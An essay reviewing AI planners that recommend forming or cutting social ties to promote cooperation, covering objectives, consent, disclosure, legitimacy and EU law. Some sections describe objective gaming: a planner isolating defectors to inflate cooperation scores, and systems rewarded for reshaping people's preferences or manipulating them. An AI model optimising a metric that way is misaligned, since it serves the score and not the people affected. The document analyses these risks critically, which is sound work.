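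Total earnings are a common choice. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, judges a planner that rewards and punishes simulated learners by the sum of their rewards, and *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* does the same with agents whose traits the planner cannot observe. Other researchers combine measures. The AI Economist, for example, multiplies productivity by equality, according to *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI systems that learn social and economic rules. Multiplying total earnings by one minus the Gini coefficient gives 1.44 for the dense network above and about 1.30 for the sparse one. Keeping the ties therefore scores slightly higher, but giving equality a little more weight would reverse the result.

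Equality is a poor goal by itself. In one simulation in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, sharing resources equally made cooperation collapse. On three of the four network types, the Gini coefficient fell almost to 0 because everyone was equally poor. On the fourth, it rose close to 1 because a very few people held the little that was left.

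The best outcome on every measure is for all sixteen people to have ties with one another and cooperate. Each person then earns 0.75 a round, so earnings are equal and the group's total is as high as it can be. Most groups will fall short of this, and the measures differ in how they rank the other outcomes.

### The reward behind the learned planner

McKee and colleagues write that they aimed to build a planner that maximises cooperation, but they trained it on "a combination of capital level and recommendation quality". The paper's main text does not define recommendation quality or give the weight of each part, and refers readers to a supplement for details.

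Capital is roughly a count of cooperators, with each weighted by their number of ties. Someone who cooperates with twelve neighbours adds 0.60 a round to the group's capital, and someone who cooperates with two adds 0.10, though both count equally towards the cooperation rate. Rewarding the planner for capital therefore discourages the cuts in the example above and encourages new ties for people who already cooperate. The learned planner's dense networks fit this objective well.

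Maximising capital also favours ties between cooperators and defectors, since each tie adds 0.05 a round to the pair's combined earnings. The planner's early leniency towards defectors may therefore come partly from its objective and partly from how people respond to cooperative neighbours. A planner trained only on the cooperation rate might have learned to be harsher. Training such a planner and testing it on people would show how much the objective matters.

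The planner's later strictness is harder to explain. Cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector reduces the group's total payoff by 0.05 in every remaining round, and near the end there is little time for the cut to improve anyone's behaviour. The planner may have been stricter because cooperators had become valuable by then. A cooperator with twelve neighbours adds 0.60 to the group's total each round, so a cut makes up for that round's loss if it makes the cooperator about eight percentage points more likely to keep cooperating (0.05 / 0.60).

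The other possible reason is recommendation quality. Adding a second term to a reward can change a policy considerably. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a planner that could reward or penalise two simulated players, though doing either lowered its own reward. It first learned to reward cooperation. As cooperation spread, these payments reduced the planner's reward more, and it switched to penalising defection.

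Equality is not one of the two named parts of the objective, but groups with the learned planner ended with little inequality. A designer cannot count on this result, because defectors earned more than cooperators on average in every round. If the same few people had defected throughout, the total could have been just as high but much less evenly shared.

### Raising the score without helping people

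A planner could raise the cooperation rate by isolating defectors. Suppose ten of sixteen people cooperate, and the planner persuades them to cut every tie with the other six, who also separate from one another. If the measure counts only people who still have neighbours, cooperation rises from 62.5% to 100% without anybody changing their behaviour. If it counts everyone, isolation can still raise the rate, because choosing to cooperate costs nothing for people with no neighbours to pay for. Having the planner maximise total earnings would partly discourage this, since cutting ties between cooperators and defectors lowers total earnings.

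Players could exploit the same loophole. An isolated defector can cooperate for one round without losing anything. Because the learned planner has no memory, it would treat the player as a cooperator and recommend ties with nearly all the others. Once enough of them had accepted, the player could defect again. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that learned rules are not guaranteed to withstand this kind of strategic behaviour, and that people who know their choices will train a system may try to influence what it learns. Experiments of fifteen rounds with players new to the game are a weak test of either problem.

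A group can also cooperate at other people's expense, as when companies agree to keep prices high and their customers pay more. Tacchetti and colleagues discuss a study in which simulated bidders learned to collude in repeated auctions, more often when the winner paid their own bid than when the winner paid the second-highest one. Colluding bidders gain by keeping their bids low, which leaves the seller with less money.

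This problem doesn't appear in the laboratory game because the researchers pay for the benefits. Suppose instead that every 0.10 a neighbour received took 0.08 from someone outside the group. Each act of cooperation would still earn the group 0.05 per neighbour, but the group and outsiders together would lose 0.03. A planner that maximised the group's capital would promote cooperation just as strongly as before. Counting outsiders' losses would fix the measure, but a planner with data only on the group's own network couldn't count them.

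Cliques can do similar harm with no money involved. If the planner's score covers only members, ties to outsiders add nothing to it. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that using opaque algorithms to shape networks for cooperation may have side effects, such as the polarised opinions found on social media.

Maximising a sensible measure can still lead to a bad policy if the simulated agents used in training respond differently from real people. In the AI Economist, the planner set marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level, with rates of up to 80% for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept these rates, and cite them as an example of how unrealistic agents lead to implausible policies.

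Collecting more human data helps, but designers need to know how people behave under a good policy in order to find one, and they can't observe that until they have the policy. One solution is to alternate between collecting data and improving the policy. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a system for dividing money that started with random rules, recorded how people played and voted, trained a better rule on imitations of those people, and then tested it on a new group. After about seven cycles, people preferred its rule to strong ones that humans had designed. A rewiring planner could be trained the same way, with each new group showing how people respond to the latest version.

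A score measured only while the planner runs also leaves out what happens after it stops. In Baumann's simulations, the planner guided pairs of learners to cooperate for 4,000 episodes, then was switched off for another 4,000. Cooperation lasted in some games, but others needed continued intervention. A designer who wanted a group to keep cooperating without the planner would have to make the objective cover the period after it is switched off.

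### When new ties change what people want

All these measures take people's preferences as given, but new friends or colleagues can change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an AI system should maximise when its actions can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

Standard training assumes a fixed reward function, which assigns a score to each outcome. An alternative model makes the function depend on the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. The main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he becomes a believer and wants more. His original preferences give the first exposure a score of −100, and his new preferences give each later one +100. If the system scores each exposure by the preferences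 Bob has at the time, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third, so the system does best by converting him if it can show him at least three. No policy is best by both his original and his new preferences.

Suppose Ana values a few old friends, and a planner gradually moves her into a larger and more cooperative circle. A year later she may be glad of the change, although she would have refused it at the start. Her later approval can't settle whether the change was good for her, because the planner helped produce that approval.

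The mathematics doesn't determine whether the influence is desirable either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make it seem desirable. For example, Ana might have been a lonely newcomer who distrusted strangers and learned to like them.

They compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
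| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Gives even more freedom to influence them |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or leave the person unhappy later |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their preferences on that path | May allow almost no action |
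| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Can still reward harmful influence, and makes the system less capable |
| A version of the person that someone has judged to be right | Someone has to decide which version that is |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | May allow only inaction |

The fifth objective would rule out much of what a rewiring planner does, since almost any lasting tie has some influence on the people who share it. The last objective is more promising for ties. It would allow a new tie if both people would be glad of it, judged by what they want now and what they would want afterwards. Reconnecting two old friends who had lost touch might easily pass this test, while Ana's move to a new circle would fail it. But the planner would have to predict preferences that do not exist yet, and the test becomes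 harder to pass if it also covers the friends Ana sees less often.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans is not a reliable solution. A system that plans only one step ahead gains nothing by changing someone for a later benefit, but it may still choose clickbait, which attracts attention at first but loses trust over time. The equivalent for a planner might be a tie that both people enjoy at first but soon regret.

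The laboratory studies avoid most of this because players value money the same way at the start and end of a short game. The simulated players in McKee and colleagues' training also had fixed dispositions, so the planner could not learn to change them. Real players' dispositions may change. If fairness and conformity explain why they cooperated, the planner may have worked partly by changing what defectors felt they ought to do. Many people would welcome that in a sixteen-player game but might not want a platform to use conformity in the same way to change their political or religious views.

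### Letting people vote

Designers can ask people which system they prefer instead of choosing a measure themselves. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to win votes. In each of the ten rounds of their game, four players each receive an allowance and choose how much of it to put in a common fund. One player receives 10 coins a round, and the other three receive the same or less. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then sets how much each player gets back. Players try two rules, then vote for the one they want to use in a final set of rounds played for more money.

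| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back their own contribution plus growth | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their allowance that players contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees who practised for about an hour | 62.4% |

The winning rule also paid people according to the fraction of their allowance they contributed, which helped those with small allowances, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. But when allowances were most unequal, it won only 47.4% of votes against the similar rule in the third row, which is too close to half to show which rule people preferred.

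The fourth row is direct evidence that realistic simulated players matter. The rule trained on self-interested players gave most of the money to the three poorer players, who form a majority. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off, including the poorer players. When allowances were equal, the two AI rules did about equally well.

Voting doesn't remove the need to decide what people want, because the training used predicted votes. In earlier tests, votes depended most on payouts relative to allowances, so Koster and colleagues gave the simulated players this formula:

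chance of voting for rule A = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1.4(A − B)</sup>),

where A and B are a player's total payouts under each rule, with each payout divided by the allowance. If A exceeds B by 1, the player votes for A about 80% of the time. The system therefore learned to satisfy a model of voters who care about money. For friendships or work, researchers would need a different model, and probably a richer one.

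A majority can also prefer an outcome with lower total earnings. Suppose the sixteen people in the earlier example vote on whether to cut their network to two ties each, and everyone votes for the network that pays them more. The 60% who cooperate expect to keep cooperating, so they would vote for the cut, which raises their earnings from 0.05 to 0.08. The 40% who defect would vote against it, because their earnings would fall from 0.30 to at most 0.18. The cut would pass, and the group would lose 40% of its earnings.

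Few people may feel sorry for the defectors, but the same could happen to newcomers and others who have few ties for innocent reasons. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, like those in law. For a rewiring planner, that might mean guaranteeing a minimum number of ties to everyone who wants them.

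After playing under two planners, people could vote between them based on the whole pattern of ties each one produced. Designers can't learn what people think of the whole pattern from accepted suggestions, because each suggestion is about a single tie.

### What planners that divide money can teach

The pool-sharing study described earlier gives the best evidence on what happens when a planner maximises total earnings. In the published version, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the planner divided a pool of up to 200 units among four players, and whatever they returned to the pool grew by 40%. The planner's objective was the total amount players kept over the whole game.

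Equal shares encouraged free-riding, and the pool usually ran out. Shares in proportion to each player's last contribution kept 60% of games going for all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to return and stayed out for good. The learned planner produced about 150% more total earnings than proportional sharing, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. When players returned nothing, it usually excluded them for one to five rounds, then drew them back in with a generous offer.

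Koster and colleagues turned this policy into a rule that combines equal and proportional sharing. The weight on equal sharing is

*w* = (pool / 200)<sup>22</sup>.

When the pool is full, everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units, equal sharing has a weight of 32%, and at 180 only 10%. Below that, the rule is almost purely proportional. In new groups, players earned about as much in total under this rule as under the learned planner, and their earnings were more equal. A retrained planner later beat the rule on total earnings but produced more inequality, which might be expected because it was rewarded only for the total.

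Players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than the retrained planner, and said they would rather play with it again. But players with the simple rule had read an explanation of how it worked, whereas those with the retrained planner were told only that it aimed to help all players make as much money as possible. The explanation may therefore account for some of the preference. McKee and colleagues' encouragement planner would suit a fairer test because its rule is short enough to explain. Researchers could describe the rule to some groups and tell others only the planner's goal.

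*Exploring cooperation mechanisms* extends the idea to networks of 50 simulated people with an average of four ties each. Each person has a pool that they share with their neighbours, and people whose resources fall too low can't cooperate. The planner's reward was the average person's resources. On networks with a few highly connected people, the planner brought cooperation close to 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Proportional sharing led to about 50% cooperation and a Gini coefficient of about 0.65.

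The right objective was not enough for this planner to learn a good policy. When it explored without guidance, none of eight training runs reached 90% cooperation, and average cooperation was about 5%. When it began by imitating three hand-written rules, including one based on Koster and colleagues' rule, seven of the eight runs succeeded. Poor results from a learned planner may therefore be due to the training method as well as the objective.

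The simpler rule drawn from this planner depends on how many ties people have. It protects people at the edge of the network from running out of resources, rewards contributions from those in the middle, and limits how much builds up around the best-connected. A rewiring planner might similarly consider how many ties a person has left before recommending another cut. This evidence comes only from simulations in which people copy neighbours who earn more, so it may not apply to real groups.

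Ties are harder to share out than money. A cooperator with three cooperators among five neighbours earns 0.05 a round. A planner that controls money can raise this to 0.10 by transferring 0.05 from somebody else. A rewiring planner could suggest dropping a defector, which costs the defector 0.10, or adding a cooperator, which costs nobody anything and also benefits the new neighbour. Adding ties between cooperators is therefore the cheapest way to help an exploited cooperator, but it doesn't help someone others refuse to connect with.

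Temporarily excluding a player is also riskier when the planner works by changing ties. The pool's planner can readmit a player at any time by making an offer. A rewiring planner that has separated a defector from the group can only recommend new ties, and in games that require mutual consent, each former neighbour must agree to reconnect.

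## Consent and disclosure

A planner presents each suggestion to the people it would connect or separate, but the change can also affect others. McKee and colleagues treat each answer as a revealed preference, inferring what people want from what they choose. They propose adding an exit option to future systems, which would let people stop dealing with the planner altogether.

Acceptance in the game is fairly good evidence of what a player wanted at that moment, because players had real money at stake and the software removed anyone who did not respond in time instead of counting silence as a yes. But one player's answer is not evidence of what anyone else wanted.

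### The person nobody asked

Suppose A and C cooperate and B defects. A planner advises A to drop B and form a tie with C. With the laboratory payoffs, the two changes together have these effects in each round:

| Person | Change in earnings | Say in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | Decides whether to drop B and whether to accept C |
| C | +0.05 | Decides on the new tie, if it needs both people's consent |
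| B | −0.10 | None |

The group gains 0.05 a round, and only B loses. Few people will mind, because B was exploiting A. But B can also lose out after cooperating, in which case A gains nothing from the exchange, C gains 0.05 and B loses 0.05. A planner might still recommend the exchange, for instance because it predicts that C will start defecting without another cooperative neighbour.

In the 2020 bot experiments, one member of a pair could form or break a tie alone, so the other might have had no say. According to the supplement by Shirado and Christakis, the person deciding also saw how many neighbours the other had and how many of them cooperated. A defector could therefore pick out a cooperator and form a tie that cost the cooperator 0.05 a round.

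In the 2023 study, players accept or reject changes to their connections, but the main text doesn't specify whether a change needs one acceptance or two. This could greatly affect how many recommended changes happen. Suppose cooperators accept 90% of advice to leave a defector, and defectors accept 20% of advice to leave a cooperator. Then 92% of the recommended breaks happen if one acceptance is enough, but only 18% if both people must accept.

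If A wants to end a tie with B, giving B a veto would protect B but trap A as if the network were static, because a defector has a strong incentive to refuse. Requiring both people's consent to form a tie but only one person's to end it seems a better rule, and most friendships already work that way, although B would still have no say in the break.

In the laboratory, every player, including B, gave informed consent before joining a game in which ties could change. People who did not know whether they would end up as A, B or C might well accept a rule that allows the first exchange, because it gains the three of them an average of about 0.02 each. This defence is weaker in a workplace or on a platform, where people may never have agreed to the rules and often have a good idea who will end up as B.

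### What an accepted suggestion leaves open

People can accept only what a system offers them. In the 2020 experiment, players were equally free to ignore every kind of suggestion, yet cooperation rose when the bots suggested breaking ties and fell when they suggested forming new ones. The players' answers may have shown which of the available options they preferred, but the choice of options strongly influenced the outcome for the group.

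How a system asks for consent also matters. A platform could create ties automatically unless someone objects, but people who do nothing may agree or may not have noticed. It could also offer one button that accepts every suggestion, as Twitter did with "follow all". An employee might accept a suggestion from an employer's system because refusing looks risky. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, a set of ethical guidelines for AI researchers, McKee (2023) warns about similar pressure when companies invite their own employees to take part in studies.

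Someone can also accept a suggestion while misunderstanding its purpose. A might assume that the planner's recommendation to leave B is meant to benefit A, when it is meant to keep C cooperating. In most of the 2020 groups with bots, players did not know that bots were present, let alone what they were designed to do.

McKee argues that hiding the nature or goals of AI research conflicts with participants' autonomy. Researchers who hide them need a convincing reason and should tell participants the truth as soon as data collection ends. Shirado and Christakis had a possible reason, since hiding the bots kept players' opinions of bots from influencing the results. That reason would not apply to someone operating such a system outside research.

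McKee and colleagues suggest that a language model could explain the planner's policy to the group, so that members understand the possible consequences of their choices. The explanation might sound convincing without matching how the neural network reached its recommendation. Publishing a short rule, like the one the encouragement planner follows, would be safer because people could check it against the advice they receive.

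Even people who understand each suggestion may not want the network that the suggestions produce together. For example, players accepted enough recommendations from the maximum-density planner to build denser networks than those under the learned planner, and cooperation then collapsed. A new tie can look attractive to both people while most of the group still cooperates, but nobody had a chance to accept or reject a network in which everyone has many neighbours and few of them cooperate.

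### Leaving people without a planner's help

A defender of planners can say that planners only help people do what they are already entitled to do. People hurt third parties whenever they choose their own partners, and we do not normally expect them to ask permission. If A had noticed B's defection and left without any advice, B would have lost the same 0.10 a round. In the experiments without AI, people chose to leave many defectors and some cooperators.

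This is a good reply to the claim that A needs B's consent, but it is less convincing as a defence of everything a planner does, because a planner can give the same advice to all of B's neighbours at once.

Suppose B defects and has six cooperating neighbours. Under the 2020 rules without bots, each neighbour has a 2.5% chance per round of being able to leave, so B loses an average of only 0.15 ties a round even if all six want to go. In the last round, the encouragement planner recommends cutting each of these ties with a probability of 72.2%. If the neighbours follow 70% of this advice and can cut ties unilaterally, B loses about three ties in one round, and B's earnings fall from 0.60 to 0.30.

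Part of this gap arises because the 2020 players could rarely change their ties. But six people who decide for themselves will also notice and forgive different things. A planner applies one judgement to all six ties, so a mistake about B affects them all. The learned planner has no memory and could easily make such a mistake about someone who defected once by accident.

People can ask a neighbour for an explanation or try to make amends, but they cannot do either with an AI planner they have never heard of. It therefore seems reasonable to tell people when a system is advising others about them and to give them a way to correct its mistakes, but not to let them veto its advice.

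### What an exit option would cover

An exit option could stop only the suggestions a participant receives, or also the suggestions other people receive about that participant. With the first kind, the planner could still advise others to cut ties with someone who had opted out. The second kind would prevent this, but the person would also receive no introductions. Defectors who expected to lose ties might accept that trade-off.

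The second kind of exit also quickly reduces what a planner can do. If four of the sixteen people leave the system, 66 of the 120 pairs remain, and if eight leave, only 28 do. A group that depends on its planner might therefore pressure members to stay, which would make their consent less free. McKee and colleagues did not test an exit option, so it is unclear how many people would use one or whether cooperation would survive.

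### When people know that an AI is involved

People cannot agree to a system they do not know about, but telling them about it might change how they behave. In an extra condition of the 2020 experiment, Shirado and Christakis told players in eight groups which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from bots. Cooperation still rose in these groups, where the bots used the break rule.

The supplement shows this result in a graph but does not statistically compare visible and hidden bots. With eight groups in each condition, a difference of less than about 13 points could easily go unnoticed if final cooperation rates varied between groups as much as starting rates did. Disclosure did not remove the benefit, but it may have reduced it. The players learned where the suggestions came from but not the rule behind them.

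Two later studies found that people cooperate less when they know that an AI is or may be involved. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five two-player games, with no feedback between games. Sometimes ChatGPT decided for a player's partner, who still received the money. In a trust game, 62% of players trusted their partner when ChatGPT decided for the partner, compared with 74% when the partner decided. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of players cooperated when ChatGPT decided for their partner, compared with 56% when the partner decided.

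This caution was only partly justified. ChatGPT cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma, so players had no need to protect themselves from it, but in the trust game it often failed to repay people who trusted it. Players who had used ChatGPT before reacted much like those who had not.

When players knew only that their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did with a person. Players also handed over slightly more of their decisions when their partners could not find out (41%) than when they could (38%). Dvorak and colleagues conclude that transparency needs to come with measures that increase trust, such as rigorous independent testing.

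In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) found that uncertainty alone can be enough to reduce cooperation. Their participants played once in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project, which returned 0.4 of each token to every member. The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Half of them learned that nobody else in their group could use it, and the other half that some members might. Average contributions were 9.53 tokens in the first case and 7.39 in the second, a fall of 22%. (The paper's figure of 29% is relative to the lower amount.)

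The evidence for this fall is fairly weak (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test). But the same people put less effort into a second game, in which the group's result depended on its least hard-working member. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the opposite, because they thought AI advice would help people coordinate. Participants also felt less close to members who might use AI, and believed others would consider a smaller contribution acceptable.

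Their suspicion was reasonable for some AI models but not others. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked each of two models 100 times for advice on the first game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, whereas Gemini 3 Fast did so 43 times and recommended contributing everything 54 times.

The AI had a different role in each experiment:

| | Visible bots, 2020 | Dvorak and colleagues | Atella-Suri and Kube |
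|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Cooperates as a neighbour and suggests breaks | Makes the partner's decision | May advise other members |
| What players know | Which neighbours and suggestions are the bots' | Whether the AI or the partner decides | That others may use AI |
| Times people play each game | 30 rounds | Once in each role | Once |
| Result | Cooperation still rises | 49% cooperate, compared with 56% | 7.39 tokens, compared with 9.53 |

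These results do not directly conflict. The 2020 game could hardly have revealed a reluctance to cooperate with bots, because a player who wanted to withhold 0.10 from a bot had to withhold it from every human neighbour too. Players could also judge the bots' suggestions without trusting the bots, since the game showed them whether the other person had just defected. In the later experiments, players had to guess what the AI would do or recommend.

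Repeated play might also help people get used to an AI, but evidence suggests that it is not always enough. Atella-Suri and Kube describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Participants cooperated more with bots than with other people, but the bots' advantage disappeared when participants learned that they were playing with bots.

The visible bots are the closest comparison for a planner that only recommends ties, because such a planner is neither a partner nor an adviser on whether to cooperate. The loss of closeness that Atella-Suri and Kube found could still matter, because people might feel less attached to neighbours who chose them on an AI's advice. Researchers could test this by running the same planner in three sets of groups, telling the first nothing about it, the second that it exists, and the third its rule as well.

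If disclosure lowered cooperation, operators would have a reason to hide their planners. But they could not then cite accepted suggestions as proof of consent, because the benefit would depend on people not knowing what they had accepted.

### Experiments on platforms

Players in the laboratory at least know that they are taking part in a study, but LinkedIn's members did not know when the company tested versions of its friend recommender on more than 20 million of them. The New York Times reported on the tests after the results appeared in 2022, and critics objected that the tests could have affected people's job opportunities without their knowledge. LinkedIn responded that it had acted in line with its user agreement and privacy policy.

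In LinkedIn's defense, its members would have seen some version of the recommender anyway, and the company could not have known without a test which version helped people find work. But finding work matters a great deal to people, and the members had no opportunity to refuse.

McKee follows US research rules in defining participants as people who provide information to researchers, particularly in studies meant to produce general knowledge. A company's test of its own product may fall outside this definition. But researchers also used LinkedIn's results to test a general theory about weak ties. If researchers decide to use such data only after a test has ended, it is too late to ask people whether they want to take part.

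A user agreement is a poor substitute for informed consent by McKee's standards. Participants should learn what a study is about, what it involves, its risks and benefits, and how to withdraw. Members learn almost none of this about a particular test from a general research clause.

The guidelines also say that risks should ideally be no greater than those of daily life. If a platform could meet this standard with any version of its recommender by arguing that members already use one every day, it could make almost any test acceptable by changing the feature often enough.

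McKee used a language model to check papers published at two major AI conferences from 2021 to 2023. Among those that collected data from people, only 17.5% reported obtaining consent. Some researchers may have obtained consent without reporting it.

McKee also recommends independent ethical review by people with no financial interest in the results, because a company's interests may differ from those of its participants. A committee at Yale approved the 2020 bot experiments. A committee at Google DeepMind, the company that built the learned planner, reviewed the planner's experiments. McKee, who works there, lists this committee among the newer alternatives to official review boards, but an internal committee probably cannot be fully independent of the company's interests.

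Rewiring makes it harder to withdraw from a study. Participants in most studies can leave and may be able to have their data removed, but someone who leaves a rewiring experiment on a real platform keeps the ties it created and does not automatically regain those it ended. Even if everyone who receives suggestions consented, their consent would not cover people whom the system suggests less often because of the experiment.

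The operator of a planner for a class, a team or a small online forum could avoid some of these problems by asking the whole group for consent in advance. Members could read the rule, agree on how to stop the planner, and decide what happens to people who do not want to take part. On a platform with millions of members, some will always refuse, so an operator that wanted to rewire the whole network would need a justification other than everyone's consent.

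## Who may run such a planner, and what the law says

Whoever runs the planner decides which suggestions people see, and so has power over how the group is connected, even if everyone freely accepts every suggestion. Whether the operator has a right to that power is a question of legitimacy, which individual consent doesn't settle. People may be happy with the suggestions they receive and still want to know who appointed the operator.

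### Four views of the operator's right

Platforms already shape people's ties, mostly for profit. On one view, if somebody is going to do this anyway, a system that aims at cooperation seems better than one that aims at activity on the site. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) gives this view some support in *Lecture I*, which studies "algorithmic intermediaries", the systems through which people now connect, such as social networks, search engines and messaging apps. In his account, these systems have so far reshaped society as a side effect of a few people's pursuit of profit, but the same power could serve liberty, equality and self-government. He would keep this power because people gain too much from these systems to give them up, and because somebody has to set rules for how their users treat each other.

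But Lazar argues that a good aim is not enough, because it also matters how power is used and who holds it. Suppose A governs B, C and D for good ends. If nothing limits A, the others are still at risk from A's mistakes or changes of mind. If A alone decides which ends are good, the others are not A's equals and do not govern themselves. Lazar does not think good results can excuse these faults when the operator could reasonably correct them, except in emergencies.

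The two views differ most over what a prosocial aim changes. Lazar defines governing as settling, applying and enforcing a community's norms. Blocking copyright infringement is governing because it enforces a norm, while showing someone a targeted advertisement is only an attempt to influence them. A planner that cuts defectors' ties enforces a norm about how people should behave. By this standard, the prosocial aim that makes the planner attractive also strengthens the demand that whoever runs it have the authority to do so. The demand still applies to an ordinary link recommender, since Lazar thinks intermediaries set norms whether or not their designers mean to.

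Lazar lists five requirements for how an operator should use power. People must be able to influence the rules, see how the operator applies them, expect consistent treatment, hold the operator to account, and resist. Law meets some of these largely as a side effect of how it works. It depends mainly on people knowing the rules and choosing to follow them, so they can also criticise the rules or openly break them. A planner can work without anyone knowing its rule, and a defector cannot refuse suggestions that go to other people.

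The learned planner separates defectors from each other, which could make resistance especially hard. In a real community, some of the people it classed as defectors might be objecting to its definition of cooperation, so it would be separating the people with the most reason to organise against it. Lazar warns more generally that intermediaries can divide people and undermine collective action.

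Lazar holds that the authority to govern must come from the governed community through democratic procedures. He gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures careful, but he thinks it lacks authority because the company created it unilaterally.

Lazar also wants those who govern to rely on reasons that people with different values can broadly accept. He thinks this is harder for algorithms than for law, because a law can leave a subject out, while a recommender has to rank somebody first. Everyone agrees on what counts as cooperation in the laboratory, but at work a planner might class someone who refuses unpaid overtime as a defector, while colleagues campaigning against overtime would call that person loyal.

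A third view, from work on freedom of association, is about the company people owe each other. In *Freedom of Association: It's Not What You Think* (2015), the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argues that people may refuse to associate with someone only if that person does not need their company, because everyone has basic social needs that somebody has to meet. Many liberals understand the freedom more broadly, as permission to choose one's own company and refuse anyone else's. In *Being Sure of Each Other* (2020), Brownlee defends a human right against social deprivation, a lasting lack of decent human contact.

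On this view, six cooperators may each be entitled to leave a defector, but if all six leave, the defector may have nobody. None of the six can predict this, but a planner with data on the whole network can. Its operator therefore has a responsibility that no single neighbour has, and could meet it by ensuring that the planner never recommends cutting someone's last few ties. The learned planner mostly left defectors with some ties, but its published objective did not guarantee this.

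People's interest in choosing their own company also protects defectors from the planner's advice. In the game, two defectors lose no money by separating. But two colleagues who rarely help the team may be good friends, and a system that always advised them to part would interfere with a friendship they value.

McKee and colleagues take a fourth view, which emphasises control by the people affected. They say participatory and democratic methods will be particularly important, and that communities should be able to withdraw from a system, contribute to it, steer it or resist it. This is close to Lazar's position but slightly less demanding, since people can steer or resist a system they never authorised. The view does not specify who belongs to the community or how it should decide. McKee and colleagues also ask who should fund such systems, which matters because members who vote on a planner's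 rule have little control if a company pays for the system and can retrain it whenever it likes.

### A forum that votes and a platform that does not ask

In a hypothetical forum, 400 volunteers answer technical questions. The organisers publish the rule by which a planner would suggest work partners, based on how often people have helped. After a month of discussion, members vote 280 to 120 for a six-month trial, with another vote at the end. Anyone can appeal against their rating, and an elected moderator can switch the planner off.

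This arrangement is acceptable under all four views, though the 120 still have some complaint. Lazar thinks democratic authorisation weakens the complaint of people who are subject to a decision, including those who could have voted and chose not to. The vote does less to weaken the complaint of people who join later, which is a reason to repeat it. Brownlee's concern is also fairly mild here, because losing ties on one forum seldom leaves a person without company, though it could for a housebound member whose friends are all on the forum.

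The planner can also influence the second vote. By then, frequent helpers will have more ties, and members with low ratings will have fewer contacts to persuade. Switching the planner off a few weeks before the vote would help only partly, because the ties it created would remain. The forum could also give opponents a way to address all members directly.

Suppose a national platform with 20 million users adds the same planner to its friend suggestions without asking anyone, hoping to make users more helpful to each other. Under the first view, this would be acceptable if the results were better than the old recommender's, but no field study has shown that they would be. Even with that evidence, the platform would have no good answer to Lazar's question about who may govern, because users who accept its terms of service have no say in them.

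Lazar points out that small effects on individuals can add up to great power, and that platforms influence friendship and romance, which liberal states largely leave alone. Someone who becomes hard to find on a national platform may have few other ways to meet people, so exclusion does more harm there than on the forum. Leaving is also harder if most of a person's contacts stay.

Nobody authorised the platform's old recommender either, but that is a criticism of the old recommender and does not give the new one any authority. The platform may have good reason to change its objective at once, and it can still involve users in deciding what the objective should be. A referendum of 20 million people on a technical rule would be clumsy. A randomly selected panel of users could study the rule in detail, but it would need the power to change or stop the planner. If the company could ignore the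 panel, the panel would have the same weakness that Lazar sees in the Oversight Board.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

European Union law bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others, but it does not require an operator to obtain this kind of authority. The AI Act's original list of bans, in Article 5, has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on the bans two days later. Its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes them as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

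The manipulation ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The person harmed need not be the person deceived. If a planner tricked A into cutting ties with B, the ban could therefore apply because of the harm to B, even though B received no suggestion.

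Most planners would probably fall outside this ban. An open suggestion that people can ignore is not deceptive, and losing 0.10 a round is not significant harm. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, hosted by the law firm Sidley, define significant harm as a significant adverse effect on physical or psychological health or on financial and economic interests. Relevant factors include how many people are affected, how vulnerable they are, how the effects accumulate, and how long the harm lasts. A planner that secretly steered users away from someone for months, until that person lost work or became ill, would be much closer to being prohibited.

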